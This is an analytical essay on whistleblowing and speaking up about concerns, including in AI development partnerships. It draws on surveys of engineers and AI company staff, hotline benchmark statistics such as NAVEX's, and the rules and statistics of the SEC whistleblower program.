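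Michael Parke, Elad Sherf and Sofya Isaakyan found evidence in 2021 that how much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they had influence, while how much they held back depended more on psychological safety. The same person can do both, for instance by raising five small bugs and keeping quiet about a dangerous release. Removing fear may lead people to raise concerns they are holding back, but an engineer who has to find the right person at another company must also believe the effort is worthwhile.

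Both beliefs appear in Widder and colleagues' interviews. One engineer called raising a concern with a client "one of the most terrifying moments in my life". Another pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas who lose their jobs may have to find new ones quickly or leave the country. Such people need protection, from the partner firm as well as their own. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the company's whole business but saw no point in asking the founders to shut it down. An anonymous hotline would not have changed that engineer's mind. People who think reporting is futile might speak up if they could expect a reply by a fixed date, with reasons, from someone who can delay a release, and saw some evidence that earlier reports led to changes.

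A company that asks its staff only whether they feel comfortable raising concerns cannot tell whether they stay silent because they are afraid or because they think nothing would change. *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) offers a better starting point, with separate statements about whether people can voice their views effectively and whether institutions would properly address what they report. The answers still need careful interpretation, because someone who was afraid may prefer to say that speaking up would have been pointless, which sounds more dignified. People may also think reporting is pointless because management ignored an earlier report, in which case a campaign to encourage more reports would probably annoy them.

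### How many people report, and what happens to them

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit whose members include many large companies, runs the Global Business Ethics Survey. Its US results changed sharply between 2017 and 2020:

| US employees | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw misconduct | 47% | 49% |
| Reported it, among those who saw it | 69% | 86% |
| Experienced retaliation, among those who reported | 44% | 79% |

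More reports should mean more cases of retaliation, but not necessarily a higher share of people who face retaliation after reporting. A rise from 44% to 79% in three years is hard to explain by changes in employers' behaviour alone. Differences in who answered or how they understood the questions may also have contributed.

The survey's reporting rates are also far above the 9% in the Amsterdam experiment. In the survey, telling a supervisor is enough to count as a report, and employees decide what counts as misconduct. Someone who looked away may not remember seeing anything.

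Australian researchers found a much lower rate of retaliation. *Whistling While They Work*, a project led by Griffith University with public agencies, drew 7,663 respondents from 118 public agencies in its first large survey. About 22% of those who had reported wrongdoing said that managers or colleagues treated them badly for it. The two surveys covered different countries, sectors and years, so the gap between 22% and 79% is weak evidence about whether Australian employers behave better, but it does show that a single retaliation rate can't be assumed to apply everywhere.

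The second phase of the project surveyed 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand, including private companies. Those who had reported concerns were much more likely to describe stress and isolation than dismissal. Some of this harm is unintentional. For example, an investigation may take months, during which colleagues avoid the person whose report started it. An engineer might therefore regret reporting a concern even if the developer and its partner both keep a promise never to dismiss anyone for doing so.

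In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran published a meta-analysis of 26 samples with a total of 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to whether people intended to report than to whether they had actually reported. This fits the gap between prediction and behaviour in Amsterdam. Retaliation depended more on the workplace and the circumstances of the report than on who reported, which is a reason to look at managers and procedures before looking for unusually brave employees.

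### What software engineers did about their concerns

These large surveys mostly concern misconduct. Widder and colleagues instead used an open question to ask software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They recruited through Twitter, message boards, the blog of the programming site Stack Overflow and a developer meetup. They received 115 replies from May to August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

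The response depended largely on how much of the business the concern called into question. An engineer who noticed an error in a simulation of construction cranes got an enthusiastic response and a big investigation. Another engineer, asked to build an app feature that tracked employees' locations, suggested switching it off whenever employees left the work site. The manager agreed about privacy but said the change was too much work. The homework tutor's missing filter is like the crane error. A filter that runs but is too weak is closer to the tracking feature, because improving it would take time that the company wants to spend on something else. If the engineer doubts that ten-year-olds should have an AI tutor at all, the engineer will most likely resign.

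Several people got results by presenting an ethical concern as a business problem. One researcher, worried about a system for identifying people by their faces, argued that the team was too small to build it and persuaded management to switch to checking whether two photographs showed the same person. This can work well inside a company, but it leaves a misleading record. If the team had later hired more people, neither management nor a partner firm reading the file would have seen a written reason to avoid returning to the original plan.

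Others protested without telling anyone. One engineer deliberately did a poor job on software for getting past spam filters, and another only pretended to finish a task. When engineers do this, managers see slow work rather than a warning, and they may hand the task to someone else. Open refusal was sometimes more effective. An engineer on hospital software told a manager that a rushed update would put patients at risk and refused to work on it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

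Contrary to the usual advice about workplace culture, some people found it harder to raise a concern because their boss was friendly, though trust and easy access to executives helped others to act. One interviewee found it easier to speak up when working remotely because they had less of a bond with their manager. A close relationship between partner firms may likewise make it easier to find the right person to tell, but harder to give that person unwelcome news.

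Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers often lack the power to fix problems they can see. They acknowledge that their sample cannot show how common this is, because they set out to recruit people with concerns. The 2025 survey *Who Speaks for Ethics?* included 123 software practitioners who said there were ethical issues in their software. About 19% rarely or never gave their input on such issues to more senior colleagues, but 39% did not feel that their opinions were valued, and 25% felt that they could rarely or never intervene. In this group, a lack of influence seems to have been at least as common a problem as keeping quiet.

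Many developers do not expect to resist. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers, which two Norwegian research institutions analysed. Over half regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security feature for monitoring citizens. By contrast, fewer than 4% of students in Amsterdam predicted they would go along with the experimenter. Developers may be more realistic about themselves because their job is to carry out other people's requests, though some may also think such monitoring is justified.

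### Someone else's responsibility

People who feel safe speaking up and expect to be heard can still say nothing because the problem seems to belong to another company. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. Most accepted that AI could do harm, but they usually thought someone earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

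A researcher working on general methods for improving models saw nothing particular to worry about in the project. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation placed final responsibility with the client that deployed the service, and assumed that the next engineer would know about bias. Closer to the users, the technical lead at a firm making virtual reality products for defence clients was glad that programme managers dealt with customers, and distrusted Facebook, which owned the platform the products ran on. Each had a reasonable explanation of why someone else was better placed to act, but if everyone reasons this way, no one acts. Hopkins and Klyman call this a "nobody's fault" environment.

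Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can use one without knowing how it works inside. Modularity is useful for writing code, but it also encourages people to treat the other company as something they don't need to understand. The problem gets worse as a company gains clients. One participant knew all the current clients and what they did, but expected to lose track once there were 10,000.

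In one exception, a computer vision engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that the team's system would record their breaks as idleness. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. This kept the team's system from being used on those workers, but nobody told the client why the project had low priority, and another supplier could have taken the job.

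The study dates from before most companies started building products on large commercial language models, and developers now have usage terms that at least mention what customers may do. Interviews with 27 people also cannot show how common the attitude is. But if it is at all common among partner firms, protecting people who report concerns will not be enough. Each firm will also have to tell its staff which hazards in the other's product to report, and to whom.

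### Contractors and employees

There is little evidence on whether contractors report concerns less often than employees. Most of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed worked as contractors, for firms that sell to other businesses or for companies outside the technology industry. But only 15 of their 115 survey respondents were part-time or contract workers, too few for a useful comparison.

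The interviews show how a client can put pressure on someone it doesn't employ. A consultant who resigned after being asked to do something illegal said that getting on with the client affects future contracts. Another interviewee, on a contract in the aid sector, raised an ethical concern with a director. The director could not end the contract, but said that the sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was pretty much over. A rule against dismissal would not have helped, because the threat was about getting hired elsewhere in the sector.

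Contractors are sometimes in a stronger position than employees to raise concerns. Widder and colleagues found that doing so was especially stressful for full-time employees, whose whole income came from one organisation. One contractor had enough savings to drop a client, and another's resignation seems to have led the client to cancel the project. An experienced consultant with six clients can probably afford to lose one, whereas a data labeller who depends on a single platform cannot. Savings, visa status and other sources of work may be better predictors of who will keep quiet than contractor status is.

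Contractors may also do the safety work. Widder and Nafus found that companies often gave them ethics tasks that did not fit neatly into the development process, partly because such tasks could take an unpredictable amount of time. The person filling in a risk assessment may then be the first to notice a worrying answer but be very unlikely to be invited to a meeting about it.

### People inside AI companies

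*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Over half had done so more than once. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing company shares (40%).

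The headline overstates what the question covered, since someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy figure in a sales presentation would also count. The question asked only about silence caused by fear, so it would miss people who were unafraid but thought speaking up was useless. People with something to say about the subject are also probably more likely to respond. If a researcher invites 1,000 workers and 100 reply, 82 of whom have kept quiet about a concern, the share of all 1,000 who have done so could be anywhere from about 8% to 98%.

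*AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), gives a more detailed account of what insiders think. AIWI is a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and campaigns for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. It interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and says that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One person wrote of the procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken part in whistleblowing training.

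AIWI has a cause to promote and does not give the number of interviews, so "a large share" is hard to interpret. But the remark about training points to a problem that a company can check for and fix in an afternoon. People thinking about reporting need to be able to read the rules without anyone noticing, and staff at a partner firm may not be able to read them at all. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy only applied to xAI employees.

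AIWI also looked at six well-known whistleblowers from AI and technology companies and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside. In Beri and Baker's older sample, half went to an outside party first. Neither sample includes people who tried an internal channel, got nowhere and gave up, because their cases would not have become public.

Companies could survey their own staff, but favourable ratings may hide concerns. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same topics with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on the cutoff for a favourable rating, the employee rated a topic favourably and then raised a substantive concern about it. Even in conversation, employees softened their criticisms and avoided assigning blame. Some of the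 concerns may have been minor ones that only persistent questions would bring out, but a manager who saw only the ratings would have missed them.

Senior managers may be especially likely to believe good scores. An international survey by the public relations firm Edelman (2026) found that 79% of executives thought management always told employees the truth, compared with 46% of staff below management level. It also found that 77% of employees worried about losing their jobs. At firms that use AI rather than build it, staff may also stay silent about errors for fear of seeming resistant to innovation, according to a warning described in HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*.

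AIWI is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University that may provide better data on the leading developers. It covers what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. To keep out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part, but the labellers, outside testers and customers' engineers who work with the same models are not invited.

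## Company hotline records

A company hotline logs each report as it arrives, so its records do not depend on what people remember or will admit years later. The typical hotline is a phone number and a web form, often run by an outside firm that also supplies case-tracking software. The records leave out people who never reported their concerns, and they show what an investigator concluded rather than what happened. But they cover millions of reports, and two researchers have compared companies' use of their hotlines with the lawsuits that followed.

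### Hotline use and later lawsuits

Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University published "Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems" in 2020. Their data came from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline services, and spanned about 15 years, according to Fox in *Advantages of a Whistleblower Reporting System*. Pelletier (2019), in *Whistleblower Hotlines*, puts the total at nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms. The reports concerned harassment and other staff matters, financial reporting, business integrity, workplace safety, and theft or misuse of company property. NAVEX did not share names or the text of reports, so Stubben and Welch could not read the complaints to judge how serious they were.

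The researchers measured how actively a firm used its hotline in three ways, including the number of reports from employees. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* describes active use as more employees taking part and giving more information. The main results compare firms whose hotline use differed by one standard deviation. If use followed a bell curve, that would be the difference between an average firm and one that used its hotline more than about 84% of firms did.

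Stubben and Welch summarised an earlier version of the study, covering just over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The published estimates may differ from these:

| With one standard deviation more hotline use | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
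| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

If the hotline caused the difference, a firm that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years would have paid about $8 million. Stubben and Welch found no evidence that firms with active hotlines had more reports to regulators. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, says the 2020 version of their paper also linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines.

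### Why cause and effect remain open

Stubben and Welch found that firms with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits. Differences in how serious the firms' problems were cannot explain this, because a firm with worse problems should have more of both. They think the reports gave managers information early enough to act on.

Good management could also explain the result. The firms that used their hotlines most were older and more profitable. Firms used them less if they had weaker corporate governance or more discretionary accruals, which are accounting estimates that managers can adjust to make profits look better. A well-run firm may advertise its hotline and also treat people well enough that few of them sue. The time lag makes it less likely that lawsuits caused hotline use, but good management tends to last for years, so it could produce the same pattern after one year or three. A company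 could test this by promoting its hotline at some randomly chosen offices a year before the others.

NAVEX has a commercial interest in the result. It supplied the data, sponsored the podcast series in which Fox interviewed Welch, and published an article by the two researchers on its website. The finding may still be right, but it would be more convincing if a study of another operator's records showed the same thing.

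Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company can settle a complaint early without removing the hazard, and the parents of a child harmed by the homework tutor may never learn that the filter was off. If they did sue, they might sue the tutor company rather than the developer, who would then have less to gain from hearing about the problem.

### The latest benchmark figures

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. These organisations have about 77 million employees. NAVEX sells hotlines, case-tracking software and custom comparisons with other companies, so it benefits when compliance officers want more reports and worry about how they compare. Except for the retaliation figures, which pool all reports, the figures below are for the median organisation:

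| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Anonymous share of reports | 55% |
| Anonymous reports that the reporter followed up | 31% |
| Substantiated, all reports | 44% |
| Substantiated, named reports | 50% |
| Substantiated, anonymous reports | 34% |
| Days from incident to report | 8 |
| Days from report to closure | 28 |
| Retaliation claims as a share of reports | 1.2% |
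| Retaliation claims substantiated | 16% |

Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, had a similar anonymous share, 56%.

Most hotline reports have little to do with dangerous products, and nearly half concerned workplace conduct, such as incivility or discrimination. The category closest to an AI safety concern is product quality and safety, which includes claims that a product is unsafe for its intended use. It made up 0.69% of reports, or about 16,000. Investigators substantiated 69% of these, well above the overall rate, and the median time to close them was 36 days. But retailers and health care providers are the largest groups in the data, and an investigator can often check their products against a specification. An investigator could check the tutor's missing filter the same way, but not an engineer's view that a working filter is too weak for ten-year-olds.

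The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. NAVEX suggests possible reasons, including more complex cases, staff cuts and the extra checks that companies add when they use AI tools to process reports. A closed case is not always resolved. Companies closed between 15% and 25% of cases within 24 hours, depending on the category, and NAVEX warns that some had only been moved to another department. Concerns sent to another company are even harder to track, because the first company cannot look up what happened next.

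Companies also took no action on 13.7% of the reports they substantiated, and this figure rose to 35.9% at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees. Many partner firms are small, so failing to act on confirmed problems may be a bigger issue for them than persuading people to report. Only 7.1% of substantiated reports led to a change of policy, while about a third led to discipline. Discipline may be the right response to theft, but it would not fix a problem like the tutor's disabled filter.

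The hotlines received far fewer retaliation claims than the surveys would suggest. The lowest survey rate described earlier was 22%, from Australian public agencies. At that rate, the 2.37 million reports would have led to about 520,000 cases of bad treatment, but the hotlines received only about 28,000 retaliation claims. The comparison is rough, since one person may send several reports and the Australian question covered any bad treatment by managers or colleagues. Still, people who have suffered for using a channel are unlikely to use it again to complain. NAVEX itself says that few retaliation reports do not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation. The low substantiation rate is also hard to interpret, because an investigator has to establish why a manager acted, and managers can usually offer another reason.

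### Anonymous reports

Companies substantiate anonymous reports less often than named ones, but they still substantiate a third of them. The true share may be lower, because NAVEX excludes cases closed with insufficient information, and anonymous reports probably end that way more often. At the median organisation, the reporter never returned to the system in 69% of anonymous cases, so an investigator who asked a follow-up question, such as which software version had the fault, would have got no answer.

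Anonymous reports may be substantiated less often partly because they tend to concern things that are harder to prove. Across all organisations, 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous and 32% were substantiated. Of product quality and safety reports, 18% were anonymous and 69% were substantiated.

Investigators may also put less effort into anonymous reports. The Journal of Accountancy describes a study in which audit committee members found anonymous reports less credible and were less willing to spend resources on them. A study of 84 chief audit executives and their deputies had similar results. If investigators expect anonymous reports to be false and stop after one phone call, they will substantiate few of them, which will seem to confirm their expectation. The journal recommends the same investigation steps for anonymous and named reports.

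### Reports from suppliers, contractors and other outsiders

When the tutor company's engineer contacts the developer, the developer's hotline would count the report as coming from a third party. NAVEX separates such reports from those of employees:

| | Employees | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reports | 79.8% | 10.8% |
| Anonymous | 58% | 45% |
| Substantiated | 43% | 33% |
| No action after a substantiated report | 10.9% | 16.4% |

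The remaining 9.4% of reports came from people whose relationship to the organisation was unclear. The third-party share varies little between the main regions. NAVEX's *2026 Regional Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) reports a share of 10.7% for organisations based in North America, 9.7% in Europe and 8.1% in Asia Pacific.

Anonymity cannot explain why third parties' reports are substantiated less often than employees' reports, because third parties give their names more often. Given the substantiation rates for named and anonymous reports, anonymity alone would produce a rate of about 43% for third parties and 41% for employees. The actual rate for third parties is ten points lower.

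NAVEX's *2025 Whistleblowing and Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2025) found a similar gap and points out that employees have more training than outsiders and are closer to the organisation. An outsider may not know the company's rules or which team to name. Investigators may also have trouble getting evidence from another firm. The developer cannot open the tutor company's logs itself, so if the tutor company is slow to cooperate, the developer might mark a correct report as unsubstantiated.

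These figures are the best available on reports across company lines, but "third party" is a broad category that includes supply-chain workers, customers and employees' relatives. It covers both an engineer with six weeks of logs and a customer complaining about a refund. NAVEX does not give a separate rate for contractors or suppliers' staff, and their rate could easily be higher than 33%. Even at 33%, a developer that ignored outside reports would miss many correct warnings.

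### How to read report counts

A rise in reports can mean a company has more problems or that it hears about more of them. Stubben and Welch's results fit the second explanation better, at least for large listed companies. In an article on NAVEX's website, they say many executive teams told them their goal was zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling staff that the hotline exists.

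A hotline can also be broken. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested hotlines by sending companies four different inquiries about alleged misconduct. An earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good*, reports that a fifth of the nearly 250 firms had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line, a bouncing email address or a link to the wrong website. Most firms replied promptly once a report got through. A partner firm could check its own hotline the same way in an afternoon.

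Report counts also depend heavily on how organisations keep records. The median was 1.06 reports per 100 employees at organisations that tracked only their hotline and web form, and 2.36 at those that also logged emails and conversations with managers. A developer that switched to the broader method could double its count without employees raising more concerns. The median also differed by location, at 1.86 for organisations based in North America and 0.77 for those in Europe.

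Suppose firms A and B each have 1,000 employees and 20 real hazards. At A, staff report 16 of the hazards twice each and send 18 mistaken reports. At B, staff report four of the hazards once each and send one mistaken report. Firm C is the same size but has 80 hazards, and its hotline receives the same mix of reports as A's.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 20 | 20 | 80 |
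| Reports received | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Reports per 100 employees | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Reports substantiated | 64% | 80% | 64% |
| Hazards nobody reported | 4 | 16 | 64 |

A and B are equally hazardous, but B would look ten times safer if they were ranked by report count. B also has a higher substantiation rate, perhaps because its staff report concerns only when they are certain. A and C have identical hotline records, although C has 16 times as many unreported hazards.

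An outside audit can show how reporting differs between the firms. If an auditor who has not seen the hotline records finds ten hazards at each firm, staff should already have reported about eight of them at A, about two at B and about two at C. Auditors and staff may both notice the obvious hazards first, which would make the reporting rate look higher than it is.

The published benchmarks would not include firm B, because NAVEX counts only organisations with at least ten reports in the year. This cutoff also distorts the figures for small companies. A firm with 200 employees needs at least five reports per 100 employees to qualify, so in these benchmarks a small AI supplier can compare itself only with firms its size that get many reports.

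### What partner firms could share

Partner firms need to pass on the technical details of a hazard so that someone can fix it. To judge whether the channel between them works, they can share figures that say little about who reported:

- the time to action for concerns that crossed between the firms
- how many of those concerns ended in a fix, a refusal with reasons, or a referral that nobody followed up
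- the share of hazards found by auditors that staff had already reported
- the results of test messages sent to each firm's hotline

The number of reports and the share made anonymously are riskier to exchange. If a labelling firm has 12 people on a developer's project and discloses one anonymous report about it, the developer's project manager may be able to guess who sent it. Figures on retaliation claims are even more sensitive, because there will be few claims and the person accused may work for the firm that receives the figures. The firms could combine a full year of cases and withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, ten people who made reports.

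Combining the two firms' totals would hide little, since each could subtract its own number to get the other's. A hotline operator could pool figures from many partnerships, but then neither firm could tell whether its own partner was slow to respond. To find out, the two firms could let an outside auditor see both sets of records and tell each firm only whether the other had met the agreed response times.

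## The SEC whistleblower program

A person whose company ignores a hotline report can take the matter to a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, opened a whistleblower program in 2011 that pays people for doing so. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The program covers fraud and other breaches of securities law, so it has little to do with dangerous products. But a similar scheme for AI would face the same difficulty of rewarding people for coming forward without discouraging them from reporting to the company, which could fix the problem.

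### How an award works

Congress created the program in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects.

Information is voluntary if the person offers it before the SEC or another authority asks for it. It is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. The exact definitions are in *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Whistleblowers need not work for the company. *Going Dark(er)* (Platt, 2023), for example, mentions a $14 million award to Carson Block, an activist short-seller (an investor who bets that a company's shares will fall and publicises its faults).

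If the SEC wins a case with $20 million in sanctions and collects $15 million, the whistleblower's award would be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million. Because the maximum is below $5 million, the SEC would normally pay all of it, unless the whistleblower had taken part in the wrongdoing, waited too long to report it or given little help. In fiscal 2024 it paid the maximum in about 90% of such cases. A whistleblower receives no award if the SEC collects no money, as happened in fiscal 2025 to one who had identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas.

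Awards also come late. Once a case ends, the SEC posts a notice and gives people 90 days to apply. Staff then assess each claim, the claimant may contest the staff's decision, and the commissioners have 30 days to ask for a further review. By then the whistleblower may have been out of work for years. According to Platt, lawyers and other intermediaries take up to 25% of the total paid out.

Compliance officers, internal auditors and employees of outside firms hired to audit or investigate a company are some of the people best placed to find fraud, but they generally cannot claim awards for what they learn in that work. They can if 120 days have passed since they told a supervisor or a senior legal or compliance officer, or if they reasonably believe that the company is obstructing an investigation. They can also qualify by reporting to the SEC immediately to prevent substantial injury to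 the finances or property of the company or its investors. A danger to children would not meet this last exception unless it also threatened that kind of injury.

### Credit for telling the company

The SEC (2011) received more than 240 comment letters and about 1,300 form letters while drawing up these rules. Many of the comments dealt with how the program would affect companies' own reporting systems. The SEC decided to give people incentives to report internally rather than require them to.

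The program guarantees that employees who report internally first keep their place ahead of anyone who reports later, as long as they send the SEC the same information within 120 days. For example, if an employee tells the company's compliance office about a fraud on March 1 and sends the SEC the same information by June 29, the SEC treats it as having arrived on March 1, even if a colleague went straight to the SEC in April.

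If the company investigates the employee's report and passes its findings to the SEC, the SEC credits those findings to the employee, provided that the employee also writes to the SEC within the 120 days. The SEC (2024) announced an award of more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal reports led their employer to investigate and then report itself to the SEC, which had not been investigating the company until then.

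Taking part in internal reporting can also raise the percentage, although the SEC does not publish by how much. The criteria in eCFR's *§ 240.21F-6 Criteria for determining amount of award* include how promptly the person told the SEC or the compliance office of an organisation "committing, or impacted by" the violation. In a partnership, a supplier's engineer who warns the customer that the supplier is cheating would be reporting to a company affected by the violation, which the SEC could count in the engineer's favour. The 120-day rule is similarly broad because it refers to the procedures of "an entity" rather than those of the whistleblower's employer.

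Reports to Congress and other authorities also preserve the earlier reporting date for a person's SEC claim, but reports to the press do not. In May 2025 the SEC denied awards to people who had given their information to the press before giving it to the SEC, according to Law360's *Evaluating the SEC’s Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (2025). The SEC could have waived the requirement but declined to.

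### Digital Realty v. Somers

The SEC's 2011 rules originally extended Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation to employees who reported only to their employer. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, relied on this protection. When the company dismissed him, he had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC.

On February 21, 2018, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, which Somers had not done before losing his job. The Court therefore struck down the SEC's broader rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the program's "core objective" was to get people to report to the SEC, a passage that Covington's *In Digital Realty,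 the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) also quotes.

People who report only internally still have some protection. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Limits Whistleblower Protections Under Dodd-Frank* notes that an employee can still bring a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that also covers some contractors' staff. But the employee has to complain to the Department of Labor first, normally within 180 days. Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower go straight to federal court, usually allows six years, and awards double the lost pay.

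The ruling undermines the 120-day rule, which lets an employee report to the company first and keep that reporting date if they go to the SEC within 120 days. If the company fires them on day 30, before they have gone to the SEC, they have no claim under Dodd-Frank. The SEC changed its rules in December 2020 to match the ruling, and Holland & Knight's *Exponential Growth in SEC Whistleblower Program* (2022) warned that this could encourage people to go to the SEC first. A well-advised employee would probably report to the company and the SEC on the same day, since the SEC still gives credit for the internal report. The employee then has protection, but the company loses the chance to deal with the problem before a regulator knows about it.

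### Tips and awards in fiscal 2025

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. Two people sent nearly half of that year's tips, and the same two had sent more than half of the previous year's:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 24,980 | about 27,000 |
| Tips from the two prolific senders | over 14,000 | about 12,000 |
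| Tips from everyone else | about 11,000 | about 15,000 |
| Money awarded | over $255 million | over $60 million |
| People awarded | 47 | 48 |
| Awards cut for unreasonable delay | 3 | 8 |
| Awards cut for a part in the misconduct or a profit from it | 3 | 4 |
| Awards cut for interfering with internal reporting | 0 | 0 |

The total number of tips rose by about 8%, but the number from everyone except the two senders rose by more than a third. The two senders' tips had also made an earlier slight decline look like rapid growth. With those tips removed, law firm Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways From the Annual Report on the SEC’s Whistleblower Program* (2024) found a fall from 12,322 tips in 2022 to about 11,350 in 2023 and 10,980 in 2024. It concluded that tips had probably peaked, which the 2025 figures contradict.

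An intake body for AI concerns should expect similar senders, especially now that anyone can use a chatbot to write a plausible complaint in seconds. The SEC can permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five in 2025. The bar doesn't affect someone who sends thousands of tips and never asks for money. The SEC relies on a separate office of lawyers, accountants and market specialists to sort tips, and a small AI regulator might not be able to afford one.

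Award money fell, but the number of recipients hardly changed. In 2024 two people shared about $98 million from a single case, more than a third of that year's total, so the total for a year without such a case will look low by comparison. The SEC may also have become stricter. Law360 reported that the SEC denied awards in 58% of its final decisions in 2022, 75% in 2023, 67% in 2024 and just over 83% in 2025 up to early September. More weak claims would also raise the denial rate, so these figures don't show whether the SEC became stricter.

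The award cuts for delay could discourage people from trying their company first. To the SEC, someone who spends a year pressing a reluctant manager may look like someone who withheld evidence for a year, though the rules let the SEC consider whether there was a good reason to wait. The absence of cuts for interference is less informative than it seems, because a cut is possible only when someone who has otherwise earned an award knowingly obstructed or misled the company's own reporting system.

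### Who gets awards, and whether they told the company first

The SEC used to publish how many successful whistleblowers had reported internally before coming to it. Companies found the figure reassuring, since it was high. It has since become hard to find:

| Fiscal year | Insiders among award recipients | Insiders who had reported internally first |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (all awards to date) | over 40% employees, 20% contractors or consultants | 80% |
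| 2021 | about 60% | over 75% |
| 2022 | not published | not published |
| 2024 | 62% | not published |
| 2025 | not published | not published |

The 2014 figures come from summaries by two law firms, Faegre Drinker's *SEC Releases 2014 Annual Report to Congress on the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program* (2014) for internal reporting and Hunton's *SEC Publishes Annual Report to Congress on Whistleblower Program* for contractors. The 20% contractor share is the only figure of its kind here, and it represents at most four people, because Platt's notes show that only 22 whistleblowers had received money even a year later. The category was also loose, since it included people whom the company had only asked to act as consultants, according to Orrick's *Office of Whistleblower Annual Report (Version 2014)*.

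The 2021 figure also overstates internal reporting. According to the National Law Review, it includes insiders who had not reported anything internally but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew. Cleary Gottlieb's *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect In Internal Reporting* noted that a larger share of successful insiders had skipped internal reporting that year than before.

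Platt found that the 2022 report was the first since 2014 to omit, without explanation, both the insider share and the internal-reporting share. The 2024 report included the insider share again, showing that 38% of recipients were outsiders such as investors, competitors and market observers, but the figure was missing again in 2025. Platt doubts that omitting the figures protects anyone, because nobody could identify a whistleblower from a percentage, and suggests that the SEC may have lacked staff, distrusted its own data or wanted to avoid embarrassment.

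None of these figures shows how many whistleblowers reported a company other than their own employer. Platt and Cleary Gottlieb both count contractors as insiders, so a data labeller who reported a developer would probably count as an insider, like the developer's own engineers. An engineer at one of the developer's customers might count as an outsider, like a short-seller. For AI partnerships, it would be more useful to know who employed the whistleblower and which company committed the violation.

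### Do rewards bring out more information?

The False Claims Act, which long predates the SEC program, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Most of the evidence on whistleblower rewards comes from this law.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore sue under the False Claims Act, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

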